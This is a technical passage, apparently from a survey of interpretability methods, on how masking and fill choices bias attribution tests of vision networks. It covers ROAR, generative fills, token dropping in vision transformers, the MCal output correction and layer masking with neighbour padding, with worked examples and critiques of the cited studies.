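An attribution method can therefore improve its ROAR score just by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of various methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred methods, the raggedness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

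This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original benchmark. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Their advantage may come partly from finding the important pixels and partly from removing them in one piece. Comparing them with random patches of a similar size and shape could separate these two effects, which a random ranking of single pixels can't do.

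*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect. Its method did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but matched them once its maps were smoothed too.

Scattered gaps cause a different problem when the network isn't retrained. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in accuracy to the isolation of the remaining pixels rather than to the lost information. Scattered gaps also create far more edges than a block of the same area. Tests with scattered masks can therefore overestimate the damage from masking when they use the original network and underestimate it when they use a retrained one.

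### When the fill restores the hidden feature

Experimenters use generated fills to try to answer the more natural question of how the network would respond if the hidden part of the picture were different but still plausible. This extends the infilling version of the sliding-patch test to larger holes. The generator draws the hidden pixels h from p(h | v), their distribution given the visible pixels v, and the experimenter averages the network's responses over several completions.

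A good generator can put back a whole masked feature, much as the sliding-patch version could put back a patch of blue sky. Suppose a unit responds with 8 to a cat's ear and with 0 when no ear is visible. The mask covers the ear, but the generator draws one in 90% of its completions because the rest of the cat is visible. The average response is then 0.9 · 8 = 7.2, a drop of only 0.8. With a grey fill that doesn't itself affect the unit, the drop is 8. An experimenter who looks only at the generator's average could conclude that the unit hardly depends on the ear.

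The experimenter can still recover the missing evidence by sorting the completions by whether they show an ear. The responses are 8 with an ear and 0 without one. Keeping the individual responses is therefore better than averaging them, provided that some completions leave the ear out. If the generator draws an ear every time, the experimenter has to prompt it for something else or use a fill that can't depict an ear.

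Even a simple fill can restore content. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden image segments and measured how the probability of the predicted class changed as more segments were hidden. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than filling all segments with the same colour, whichever colour was used. The average colour hid even less when segments were smaller, because smaller segments are more uniform in colour and their average is closer to the original.

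A generator can also add things that weren't in the original image. In one CIFAR-10 picture, the GAN used by Rong and colleagues gave a dog new patterns on its body. The GAN performed poorly when most of the image was missing, and with 90% of the pixels removed, the original network's accuracy in the test above fell to 25.46%. Added details affect a hidden unit's response as much as restored ones do. If a dog's collar and lead are visible but its head isn't, the generator may use them to fill in a face, and a face detector will respond to that face even though it may not respond to collars.

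Rong and colleagues recommend the noisy linear fill over the GAN because it takes less compute, needs no tuning and is more stable. It also makes tests of hidden units easier to interpret, since a weighted average can continue a colour gradient but can't produce an eye. A unit that responds to smooth areas may still respond to the fill.

### Networks trained to work with masks

A more thorough repair is to build a classifier that sees masked images throughout its training, so that it never needs retraining for a test. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train such a classifier together with a second network that produces the masks. For each image, the system does the following:

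1. The mask generator looks at the whole image and gives each pixel a value m between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept).
2. Random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image replaces the hidden pixels, in proportion to 1 − m.
3. A ResNet-18 classifies the masked image and the intact one.

Training rewards correct answers on both versions and similar internal representations of the two. Further terms keep the masks smooth, push their values towards 0 or 1, and keep most pixels hidden. The last requirement is necessary because classification improves when more of the image is visible. When Formby and colleagues dropped it, the generator produced nearly uniform white masks that hid almost nothing.

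The classifier loses little accuracy on intact images, scoring 69.76% on ImageNet compared with 70.22% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On masked ImageNet images it scored 68.02%. Masking reduced accuracy more on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, where the masked score was 67.04%, compared with 75.47% for the ordinary network. The masks were less selective than the training target, averaging about 0.5 in a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, compared with about 0.29 for the target.

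Formby and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet objects. The masked version was right 59.97% of the time and the ordinary network 57.23%, which suggests that the masks remove some misleading background.

They describe the visible region as sufficient for the prediction because the classifier sees nothing else of the picture, but the classifier also sees the outline of the mask. The generator sees the whole image and is trained together with the classifier, so the two could learn to use the outline as a signal for the class. The outline is easy to detect because noise looks different from most photographic content, and the smoothness term limits this signal without removing it. None of their five experiments gives the classifier the mask alone, a test Rong and colleagues ran. Another way to check would be to cut the mask into pieces and rearrange them, as in Balasubramanian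 and Feizi's test for leakage.

Such a classifier has an advantage for studying hidden units. Image-matched noise is part of its normal input, so a unit's response to a noise-filled picture is less likely to be an accident of an unfamiliar fill. However, the result applies only to that classifier, and an ordinary ResNet-18 may have different units. The classifier was also trained on smooth masks from its own generator, so a hand-placed square could still be unfamiliar to it. Removing random patches during training, as Jain and colleagues did in their study of missingness, prepares a network for a wider range of masks and avoids tying mask shape to the class.

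## Blacked-out patches, dropped tokens and corrected outputs

Training on masked images changes the network, so the experimenter is then testing a different one. A vision transformer may not need this training, because the experimenter can leave out part of the image instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues compared the two methods to find out how much missingness bias painting over the image causes. They measured class predictions throughout, so their results are only indirect evidence about hidden units.

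### The same patches, removed in two ways

Jain and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers of similar size, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called ViT-S. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. They removed a patch by painting it black for the ResNet and by dropping its token, the list of numbers that represents the patch inside the network, for the ViT. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. The same ResNet-50 saliency map set the order for both networks, so both lost the same patches.

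The ResNet gave a photograph of a flatworm three different labels, "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", each time a different set of patches was blacked out. The ViT kept "flatworm" for two of the sets and chose "sea slug" for the third. The ResNet seems to have classified the mask, since a picture dotted with black squares looks a little like a crossword.

The same thing happened across the dataset. After random removal of half the patches, the ResNet's predictions piled up in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues tracked this with the entropy of the predicted classes,

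H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c. If the network uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes equally often, H is about 10 bits. If three classes took half of all predictions between them and the other 997 shared the rest, H would be 6.8 bits. The ResNet's entropy fell severely as more patches turned black, while the ViT's stayed high.

Jain and colleagues also counted how often removing patches changed the predicted class. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Those patches are mostly background, which can contain evidence about the class, so some of the changes may reflect the loss of that evidence. But the ViT kept most of its predictions after losing the same patches, so the remaining patches still held enough information to recognise the object.

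When a prediction changed, they measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchical database of word meanings. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The ViT's new predictions remained related, as "sea slug" is to "flatworm". The comparison isn't perfectly even, because it covers only changed predictions, and the two networks' predictions changed on different images.

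The pattern also appeared with other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3, and with other fills, such as the dataset's average colour and random colours. Blurring the patches reduced the ResNet's bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred images. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones. That fits the crossword explanation, since a few big squares look less like a grid and create fewer edges for the same area.

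In another experiment, they blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still found the same other objects. The ViT's lists of objects changed less than the ResNet's. This is closer to an ordinary masking test, in which the experimenter hides one meaningful thing to see what depended on it. An experimenter using the ResNet could have concluded that it relies on the presence of people to recognise many other objects, when some of the change came from the black shapes.

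### How a transformer leaves out a patch

A ViT classifies an image in four steps:

1. Cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a token.
2. Add information about the patch's position to its token.
3. Pass the tokens through layers of self-attention, where each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens.
4. Read the class from the result.

Jain and colleagues delete tokens between steps 2 and 3. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and step 3 works with any number of them.

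For example, suppose a token assigns attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three patches. The network turns each score s into eˢ and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the experimenter drops the second patch, the other two weights become 0.88 and 0.12, which still add up to 1. If the experimenter blacks out the patch instead, it still has a token, a score and a share of the weight.

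*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses attention masking to get the same effect as dropping tokens. It keeps all the tokens but sets the attention scores of hidden patches to a large negative number, which makes their attention weights practically zero. The visible tokens then receive the same information as if the hidden ones had been removed.

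A convolutional network has no equivalent step. Leaving one value out of a filter's weighted sum is the same as setting it to zero, and the filter doesn't rescale the rest to compensate. In the earlier row of eight pixels, such zeros made an edge detector respond to a uniform surface. Removing the masked pixels and closing the gap wouldn't help either, because it would make neighbors of pixels that were far apart in the picture.

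Token dropping removes the fill value, but the mask's shape can still leak information. The remaining tokens carry their positions, which reveal the shape of the gap at a resolution of 16 pixels. This leakage is perhaps weaker than with a visible outline.

The coarse grid also makes it hard to hide small regions precisely. When a region doesn't line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches, which they describe as removing a slightly larger area. But a 32×32-pixel square misaligned with the grid in both directions touches nine patches, so the network loses 48×48 pixels, more than twice the intended area.

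The main comparison changed both the network and the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by also blacking out patches for the ViT. The ViT with black patches showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the ViT's advantage comes from its architecture or training rather than from dropping tokens.

### LIME explanations that depend on the colour

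LIME calculates its importance scores from partly hidden images, so any bias from the hiding method can affect the scores. Jain and colleagues tested this using patches as the segments and 1,000 random subsets of patches for each image. They ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between LIME's k top-ranked patches as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

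Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average, which gives a score of about 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed across fill colours only slightly better than random lists did. Changing the fill from black to white could therefore produce a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

The test may exaggerate the problem for milder fills, since it uses eight extreme colours and no mid-grey. Some disagreement could also come from LIME's random sampling. Running LIME twice with the same colour but different subsets would show how much.

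With dropped tokens, the ViT's explanations always agreed across mask colours, because the colour never enters the computation. Dropping tokens therefore removes the need to choose a colour, but the agreement is not evidence that the explanations are correct.

Jain and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. They removed the k highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions survived. For each network, they compared four rankings:

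- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a network of the same design, trained from a different random start
- LIME's ranking for the other network
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four flipped predictions at about the same rate. Black patches did so much damage that their position hardly mattered. The LIME rankings may still have contained some correct information, but this test couldn't detect it. Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks, adapted to whole patches, also did no better than random on the ResNet.

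On the ViT, its own ranking flipped predictions fastest, followed by that of its twin. The ResNet's ranking and the random one flipped few. That is the order one would expect if LIME had found what this particular ViT relies on. However, LIME built the ranking by dropping tokens and the test scored it by dropping tokens, so any distortion from dropping would affect both and could make them agree. (Balasubramanian and Feizi later used LIME scores to judge layer masking, which gives convolutional networks a counterpart to dropped tokens.)

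### What retraining changed

Jain and colleagues then trained new versions of both networks with a random half of the patches missing from each image. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and dropped the tokens for the ViT. Unlike the masks in ROAR, these masks didn't depend on the image.

The retrained ResNet kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed. Its own LIME ranking now beat the other three in the deletion test, so explanations that had been indistinguishable from random no longer were. The retrained ViT behaved much like the original. Jain and colleagues concluded that retraining matters for convolutional networks but is unnecessary for ViTs with dropped tokens.

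Covert and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. They noted that an incomplete set of patches is still an out-of-distribution input for a ViT trained only on complete images, and they found that random masking during training was important for handling such inputs properly. They judged removal by how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image, whereas Jain and colleagues looked mainly at the most probable class. Both findings can be right, because a network can keep the same top class while its probability falls from 95% to 40%.

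Which of them matters depends on the test. An experimenter who only checks whether the predicted label stays the same may be able to use the original ViT. Covert and colleagues were estimating Shapley values, which measure a patch's importance by averaging the change in output from adding it to every possible set of other patches. Some of those sets are almost empty, so the estimate depends on the model's probabilities for images that are almost entirely masked.

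*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* drops tokens on the assumption that this avoids missingness bias. Its scores rise when a network's most influential tokens lie outside the box annotators drew around the object. Three ViTs of the same design but with different training were compared on images that all three classified correctly. One version of the score averaged 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.35 for one trained with the DINO method, and 0.68 for one trained to reconstruct missing parts of images. The paper interprets a higher score as heavier use of features outside the object. But training probably also affects how each network reacts to missing tokens, so the removal itself may explain some of the difference.

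### Measuring the bias from class frequencies

Eric Wong, who worked on the 2022 study, later co-wrote a paper that qualifies its conclusion. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested attention masking on medical images in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* and found that it left most of the bias in place. They also proposed MCal, a remedy that needs much less computation and corrects the network's outputs without changing the network.

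Their measure of bias compares how often the network predicts each class with and without masks. If p(c) is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked images, then

bias = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the two distributions. It is zero when masking leaves the shares unchanged and grows the more masking changes them. Suppose a network labels half of clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels only 20% of masked scans "tumour". The bias is then 0.2 · ln 0.4 + 0.8 · ln 1.6, or about 0.19.

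The measure is closely related to the entropy in the 2022 study. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over m classes, the KL divergence equals log m − H, with the same base for both logarithms. In the earlier example, where half of the predictions fell in three classes, the divergence would be 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 bits.

Both measures use only totals. If masking switched the network's prediction to "healthy" for 20 tumour scans and to "tumour" for 20 healthy scans, the shares would stay the same and the bias would be zero. A low value therefore means that the errors have no overall direction, but there may still be many of them.

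### A correction fitted to the outputs

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and then turns these numbers into probabilities. MCal takes the list of logits z for a masked image and replaces it with

z′ = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each class. Fitting the correction takes four steps:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the predicted classes.
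2. Black out random patches and record the logits for the masked images.
3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits for each masked image predict the class of its clean version. The network's own weights stay frozen.
4. Repeat for each masking rate, from 0/16 to 15/16 of the patches, and later apply the correction whose rate is closest to that of the test image.

For example, suppose black patches tend to raise the logit for "healthy" by 2. A scan with a visible tumour might have logits of (3, 2) for "tumour" and "healthy" without the mask and (3, 4) with it, so the mask flips the prediction. If W leaves the logits unchanged and b is (0, −2), the corrected logits are (3, 2) again.

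The fitting problem is convex, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. The loss for an image whose clean prediction is class y is

−z′(y) + ln Σ exp( z′(c) )

The corrected logits are linear in W and b, so the first term is too. The second term is a convex function of the logits, so it is also convex in W and b. The sum of the losses over all images is therefore convex. Each fit took at most 5 seconds in the tests that Sridhar and colleagues timed.

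Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that training always reaches the same solution. Adding the same constant to every entry of b doesn't change the probabilities, so many solutions are equally good. With few training examples and many classes, the loss can also keep falling as the weights grow without limit. For m classes, the correction has m² + m parameters, which is 20 for four classes but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. When there are many classes, they recommend penalising complex solutions or allowing only one weight per class.

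### MCal against the other remedies

For images, Sridhar and colleagues tested ViT-B16, a larger vision transformer than ViT-S, on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue. The table gives the bias averaged over the masking rates, where lower is better.

| Images | Black patches, no remedy | Average colour | Fine-tuning on masked images | Attention masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
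| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

On the brain scans, the bias was about a fifth larger with attention masking than with plain black patches. Filling patches with the average colour was also worse than using black, perhaps because these scans have black borders, which make black patches less unusual. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the bias, leaving less than a tenth as much as MCal did.

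On the X-rays, filling with the average colour removed more than 40% of the bias, attention masking only 12%, fine-tuning 84% and MCal 95%. On the breast tissue, filling with the average colour more than doubled the bias, while attention masking removed 18%, fine-tuning 88% and MCal 98%. Because the average colour reduced the bias on one kind of image and increased it on the other, its effect would have been hard to predict.

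Attention masking did little in any of the three rows. The 2022 result seems to contradict this because its main contrast was between a ResNet with black patches and a ViT with dropped tokens. In 2026, the network without a remedy is already a ViT, so any advantage of the architecture is present in every column. The 2026 comparison therefore shows only the effect of hiding patches through attention instead of painting them black, which was also the smaller part of the improvement in 2022.

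The images also differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most objects remain recognisable when half of their patches are missing. The brain scans have four classes, three kinds of tumour and "no tumour", and a few patches can contain all the evidence. Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how missingness bias depends on the variety of the images and the architecture. Token dropping removes the need for a fill value, but on present evidence experimenters still have to measure whether it removes the bias for their own network and images.

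Sridhar and colleagues also tested language models and models for tables of numbers, where MCal had the lowest bias in all five datasets. On one set of medical questions, attention masking in the language model Llama removed more than 80% of the bias. In two of the three numerical datasets, a model's built-in handling of missing values more than doubled the bias.

MCal's advantage over fine-tuning depends partly on the set-up. MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate, while fine-tuning produced one network for all rates, trained with each patch missing half the time. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single MCal correction for all rates, it typically did worse than fine-tuning. With longer training, fine-tuning also beat MCal in some cases, though they tested this mainly on numerical data.

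The X-ray results also give a rough idea of how precise these figures are. Temperature scaling, another correction that Sridhar and colleagues tried, divides all logits by the same positive number. This can't change which class is highest, and the measure counts only the highest class, so the bias should stay the same. The published values are 0.165 with temperature scaling and 0.170 without. Differences of that size probably come from chance, such as a different draw of random masks, but the gaps between MCal and attention masking are far larger.

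### When losing the evidence counts as bias

The measure has a more basic problem, because hiding evidence should sometimes change the predicted class. Suppose a dataset has 100 scans with tumours and 100 healthy ones, and the mask hides the tumour in half of the tumour scans. A network that isn't affected by the mask at all, and simply looks for a visible tumour, would label 50 scans "tumour" and 150 "healthy". Its bias would be

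0.25 · ln 0.5 + 0.75 · ln 1.5 ≈ 0.13

This is about as large as the table's values for the unmodified network, so the figures alone can't show how much of the shift comes from the mask and how much from lost evidence.

Sridhar and colleagues have separate evidence from brain scans that some of the shift is bias. In one scan, hiding irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour remained visible. The drift towards "healthy" also persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. This evidence isn't enough to work out how much of the 0.118 is bias.

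MCal doesn't separate the two causes either. Its training target is always the prediction for the clean image, even when the mask has hidden everything that prediction was based on. In the example, 150 masked scans show no tumour, but the network predicted "tumour" for 50 of them before masking. If their logits are alike, the correction can't distinguish them, so its best output for each is a tumour probability of 50/150, or one third.

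An experimenter hides the tumour in a scan to test whether the network relied on it. The tumour probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.02 without the correction, but only to 0.33 with it. The correction makes the region look less important because it has learned to associate masks with tumours.

The target can be defended as an estimate of what the network would predict if the whole image were visible. Covert and colleagues fine-tune a ViT on a similar target and show that the best possible result is the average prediction over all the complete images that fit the visible patches. If a third of the scans that look like this have a tumour under the mask, the right estimate is one third. A generator that fills the hole with many plausible completions provides something similar, and both approaches can put the hidden feature back. But a deletion test is usually meant to measure what the network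 would predict if the tumour weren't there.

In an extreme case, the correction can erase the effect. Suppose 70% of the clean scans have tumours, and the mask hides 80% of these tumours. Out of 1,000 masked scans, 860 then show no tumour, but 560 had one before masking. The correction would assign all 860 a tumour probability of 65%, so hiding a tumour would never change the label. High masking rates and common tumours make this more likely, and LIME routinely masks half of the segments.

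The same target complicates the evidence that MCal improves explanations. Sridhar and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) on the brain scans. They measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell when only the top-ranked patches were visible, and again when those patches were hidden. Both drops were smaller with MCal, which they interpret as a sign of better rankings in the first case and a more robust network in the second.

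But MCal was trained to keep the clean prediction on masked images, so both drops should shrink even if the rankings stay the same. A correction that always returned the clean prediction would score a perfect zero on both, and masking any patch would have no effect. A fairer test would produce LIME rankings with and without MCal, then score both on a third network, such as one fine-tuned on masked images. Another check is to hide a known tumour completely and see whether the corrected prediction still changes.

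In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that masking and similar changes make a network's probabilities systematically unreliable, so that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. A network can have this related fault without favouring any class, so removing the drift towards "healthy" would not by itself make the probabilities trustworthy.

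### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in the network's learned representations. Their best evidence is that MCal didn't lower accuracy on masked images and often raised it, so the logits must still contain information about the right class that the uncorrected predictions don't reflect. Some of the gain could come from guessing common classes more often, especially at high masking rates, where little of the image remains.

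A correction at the output can work even if the distortion starts much earlier. In the earlier example with a row of pixels, a black gap made an edge detector respond with 5 where the original row gave 0. Suppose the later layers multiply this response by 0.4 and add it to the logit for "healthy". The logit rises by 2, and MCal can correct the prediction by subtracting 2, but the edge detector still responds with 5. MCal's success shows that the distortion reaches the logits in a simple form, but it is little evidence of which layer the distortion came from.

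Output correction also cannot undo every distortion. If black patches stop a unit in the middle of the network from responding to a visible tumour, the scan may end up with the same logits as a healthy one, and MCal would then have to give both the same answer. Fine-tuning could change the unit's weights so that it responds again, which may be one reason it did so much better on the brain scans.

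MCal doesn't change the results for hidden units, because it leaves every activation map in the frozen network the same. A similar correction could be fitted to a hidden layer, with the clean activations as the target, but it would learn to restore each unit's response to the content under the mask, and the test is meant to show how the unit responds without that content.

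## Layer masking: running a convolutional network on the visible part only

Layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi developed for convolutional networks, changes the network's activation maps, which remain distorted if only the outputs are corrected. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. At each layer, it fills in values just inside the edge of the masked area to extend the visible part. The method aims to reproduce the effect of token dropping in a network that can't drop parts of its input. The mask can follow an outline pixel by pixel instead of in 16-pixel patches, but the experimenter needs access to the network's internals.

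### The algorithm

The experimenter supplies an image x and a mask m, which is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. Each convolutional or pooling layer receives both and passes both on:

1. Multiply x by m, which sets the hidden cells to zero.
2. Give each hidden cell beside the edge the average of its visible neighbours, counting diagonal ones. Treat the filled cells as visible and repeat until the filled rim is k cells wide, where k is the width of the layer's filter.
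3. Run the layer as usual on the filled map.
4. Update the original mask by max pooling with the same width and stride as the layer. An output counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell.

Balasubramanian and Feizi call step 2 neighbour padding. In symbols, a layer g of width k computes

(x, m) → ( g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m) )

A ReLU treats each cell separately, so it needs no padding and leaves the mask unchanged.

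A rim of k cells is wide enough because a filter that covers a visible cell reaches at most k − 1 cells into the hole. The zeros deeper in the hole affect only outputs that the updated mask discards, so the hidden pixels can't influence the result.

The paper's text describes an average over "non-zero neighbors", but its pseudocode averages over all visible neighbours, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between them. The results can differ because many visible cells are zero after a ReLU. If the visible neighbours are 0, 0 and 6, the average is 6 according to the text and 2 according to the pseudocode.

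Many networks average each activation map over all positions before classification. Layer masking sets the hidden positions to zero and divides this average by the visible share of the map, which gives the average over visible positions. Suppose a unit responds with 2 everywhere on a 7×7 map and the mask hides 24 of the 49 positions. The plain average falls to 50/49, or about 1, and dividing it by 25/49 brings it back to 2.

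Rescaling makes the network more confident when the hidden part is irrelevant. If a unit responds with 10 at five positions and 0 at the other 44, its average is about 1. Hiding 24 of the empty positions raises the rescaled average to 50/25 = 2. The same factor applies to every unit, so the most probable class usually stays the same, but the gaps between logits grow. If we ignore the classifier's bias terms, a gap of 1 between two logits becomes about 2, which raises the leading class's probability from 73% to 88% when there are only two classes.

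When the mask hides nothing, these formulas reduce to the original network. Yet *Activation-Deactivation*, which presents a competing method, reports that the layer-masked version's output can differ from the original's even then. The cause may be in the code, for example in how it handles the image border. Comparing the two versions on a few images with nothing masked would reveal such a fault before it affects a test.

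### The row of pixels with neighbour padding

In the earlier row of eight 5s, setting positions 4 and 5 to zero made the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) respond falsely at positions 5 and 6. Neighbour padding copies the 5 at position 3 into position 4 and the 5 at position 6 into position 5. The row is uniform again, so the false responses disappear.

The result is the same if the hidden pixels formed a bright bar of 9s, because the padding doesn't use their values. A fixed fill of 5 also worked there, but neighbour padding matches the background without anyone choosing a value in advance, and its value can vary from point to point along the edge.

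The padding works less well when the two sides of the hole have different values. If positions 1 to 3 are 5 and positions 6 to 8 are 9, the padded row is 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9. The padding has created an edge in the middle of the hole, and the unit responds to it with 4 at positions 4 and 5. If the values had risen evenly from one side to the other, the response at those positions would have been 2.7.

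Padding can also put back what the mask removed. If every pixel in a row is 5, a unit that averages three neighbouring pixels gives 5 both before and after masking, because the padding replaces the hidden pixels with equal ones. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't depend on the hidden pixels. Generated fills have the same weakness, though neighbour padding is less likely than they are to recreate distinctive content.

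### How fast a hole closes

In the row, a filter three pixels wide touches a visible pixel from either hidden position, so the updated mask marks the whole row as visible. The same thing happens more slowly to larger holes. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of 1, an output stays hidden only if all nine cells under the filter are hidden. The outermost ring of the hole fails this condition, so the hole loses one cell on each side. After n layers with filters k cells wide, a hole that was w cells wide has a width of

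w − n(k − 1)

A hole 16 cells wide therefore closes after eight 3×3 layers. From then on, the network treats the area as visible, although its values come from filters that read padding. *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018) uses the same mask-update rule and notes that any mask with at least one visible pixel becomes all ones after enough layers.

Other rules avoid this but have their own drawbacks. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks*, train convolutional networks to reconstruct hidden parts of images, so the hole must last through the whole network. They use sparse convolution, which computes an output only where the centre of the filter is on a visible cell. The strictest rule would keep an output only if every cell under the filter is visible. The table gives the width of a 16-cell hole under each rule.

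| Output counts as visible if | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| any cell is visible (layer masking) | 8 | 0 |
| the centre cell is visible (sparse convolution) | 16 | 16 |
| all cells are visible | 24 | 32 |

Under the strictest rule, a visible strip 16 cells wide between two holes would vanish after eight layers. Balasubramanian and Feizi rejected the rule for this reason and because outputs along the edge contain useful information.

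Sparse convolution keeps the hole the same size but treats the missing cells as zeros. In the row of 5s, it would discard the false response at position 5 and keep the one at position 6. Tian and colleagues can accept this because they train the network with the holes in place, but an experimenter testing a finished network can't rely on such training.

The count of eight layers applies to plain stacks of layers. ResNets also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Layer masking multiplies the masks from the two paths, so a position counts as visible only if it was visible on both. The skip path contains no 3×3 filters, so it preserves a masked region that the main path would fill in.

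By then the hole may already be small. ResNet-50 begins with a 7×7 filter and 3×3 max pooling, both with a stride of 2. A patch 16 pixels wide, aligned with the usual grid, shrinks to five cells across after the filter and to one after the pooling. The skip path can preserve that cell, but can also lose it where the network halves its resolution, because the path keeps only every second cell there.

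This matters most to an experimenter who wants to interpret a hidden unit. Once a hole has closed, the experimenter can no longer tell from the mask which responses depend on padding. A second mask, updated with the strictest rule, would mark the positions that depend only on visible pixels. Few such positions remain in deep layers, but the experimenter would at least know that the responses there are mixed.

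### Results for ResNet-50

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared layer masking with black and grey fills on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 that they did not retrain. They measured classification accuracy, not the activation of hidden units. They divided each photograph into about 200 segments, either 16×16 squares or irregular regions of similar pixels found by the SLIC or Quickshift algorithm. They removed more and more segments, at random or in order of saliency, and recorded the area under the accuracy curve. This area is the average accuracy over all levels of masking, so higher is better.

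| Segments and order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Squares, most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| SLIC, random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 |
| SLIC, most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.294 |
| Quickshift, random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Quickshift, most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

With layer masking, the network's accuracy was still above 70% after a random half of the squares was removed. A DeiT, a type of vision transformer, did even better.

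With black and grey fills, removing the most salient squares first did less damage to the network's predictions than removing random ones. It should do more, because the object disappears sooner. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain this by the pattern of the holes. Random squares look like a maze or a crossword, as Jain and colleagues had found, while the most salient squares are adjacent and form a solid patch.

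The two patterns have very different amounts of edge. If 49 squares, a quarter of the image, are all separate, their borders total 3,136 pixels, compared with 448 pixels when the same squares form one block. Layer masking removes most of the contrast along these borders, and the results then fall in the normal order (0.577 for random removal, 0.484 for the most salient first). The irregular segments also support this explanation, since removing them at random hardly resembles a crossword and did less damage with every fill.

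Results for different kinds of segment are hard to compare. Balasubramanian and Feizi scored a segment by adding up the saliency of its pixels, so large segments tend to be masked first when sizes vary. The horizontal axis shows the number of segments masked, not the area. Together, these probably explain part of the low Quickshift scores in the last row.

### Padding accounts for most of the gain

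Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested simpler versions of the method. Averaged over all kinds of segments and orders, the area under the accuracy curve was:

| Version | Accuracy area |
|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.388 |
| Grey fill | 0.440 |
| Layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding | 0.450 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 |
| Full layer masking | 0.560 |

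Masking every layer but leaving zeros in the hole gains only 0.010 over a grey fill, and neighbour padding adds another 0.110. More than half of the total gain remains when the method stops after two residual blocks, which the paper describes as half of the layers. Keeping this much of the gain is plausible if small holes have shrunk to almost nothing by then.

The paper also describes a version that masks only the first convolutional layer, but the published table has no row for it. This version is the closest to filling the hole once in the image and then running the network normally, so without its results we can't tell how much of the gain requires access to the network's internals.

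Partial convolution, the method from the 2018 inpainting paper, shows how much edge treatment matters. It also carries a mask through the layers, but it multiplies each output by the number of cells under the filter divided by the number of visible ones, instead of padding the hole. In the row of 5s, the filter at position 6 covers two visible cells out of three, so the false response grows from 5 to 7.5. At position 5 only one cell is visible, so it grows from 5 to 15.

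Balasubramanian and Feizi found that partial convolution with random squares had an accuracy area of 0.192, about as low as a black fill. Partial convolution produces larger responses at the mask's edges, which an inpainting network can learn to work with during training but an existing classifier can't.

### Breaking the mask to isolate its outline

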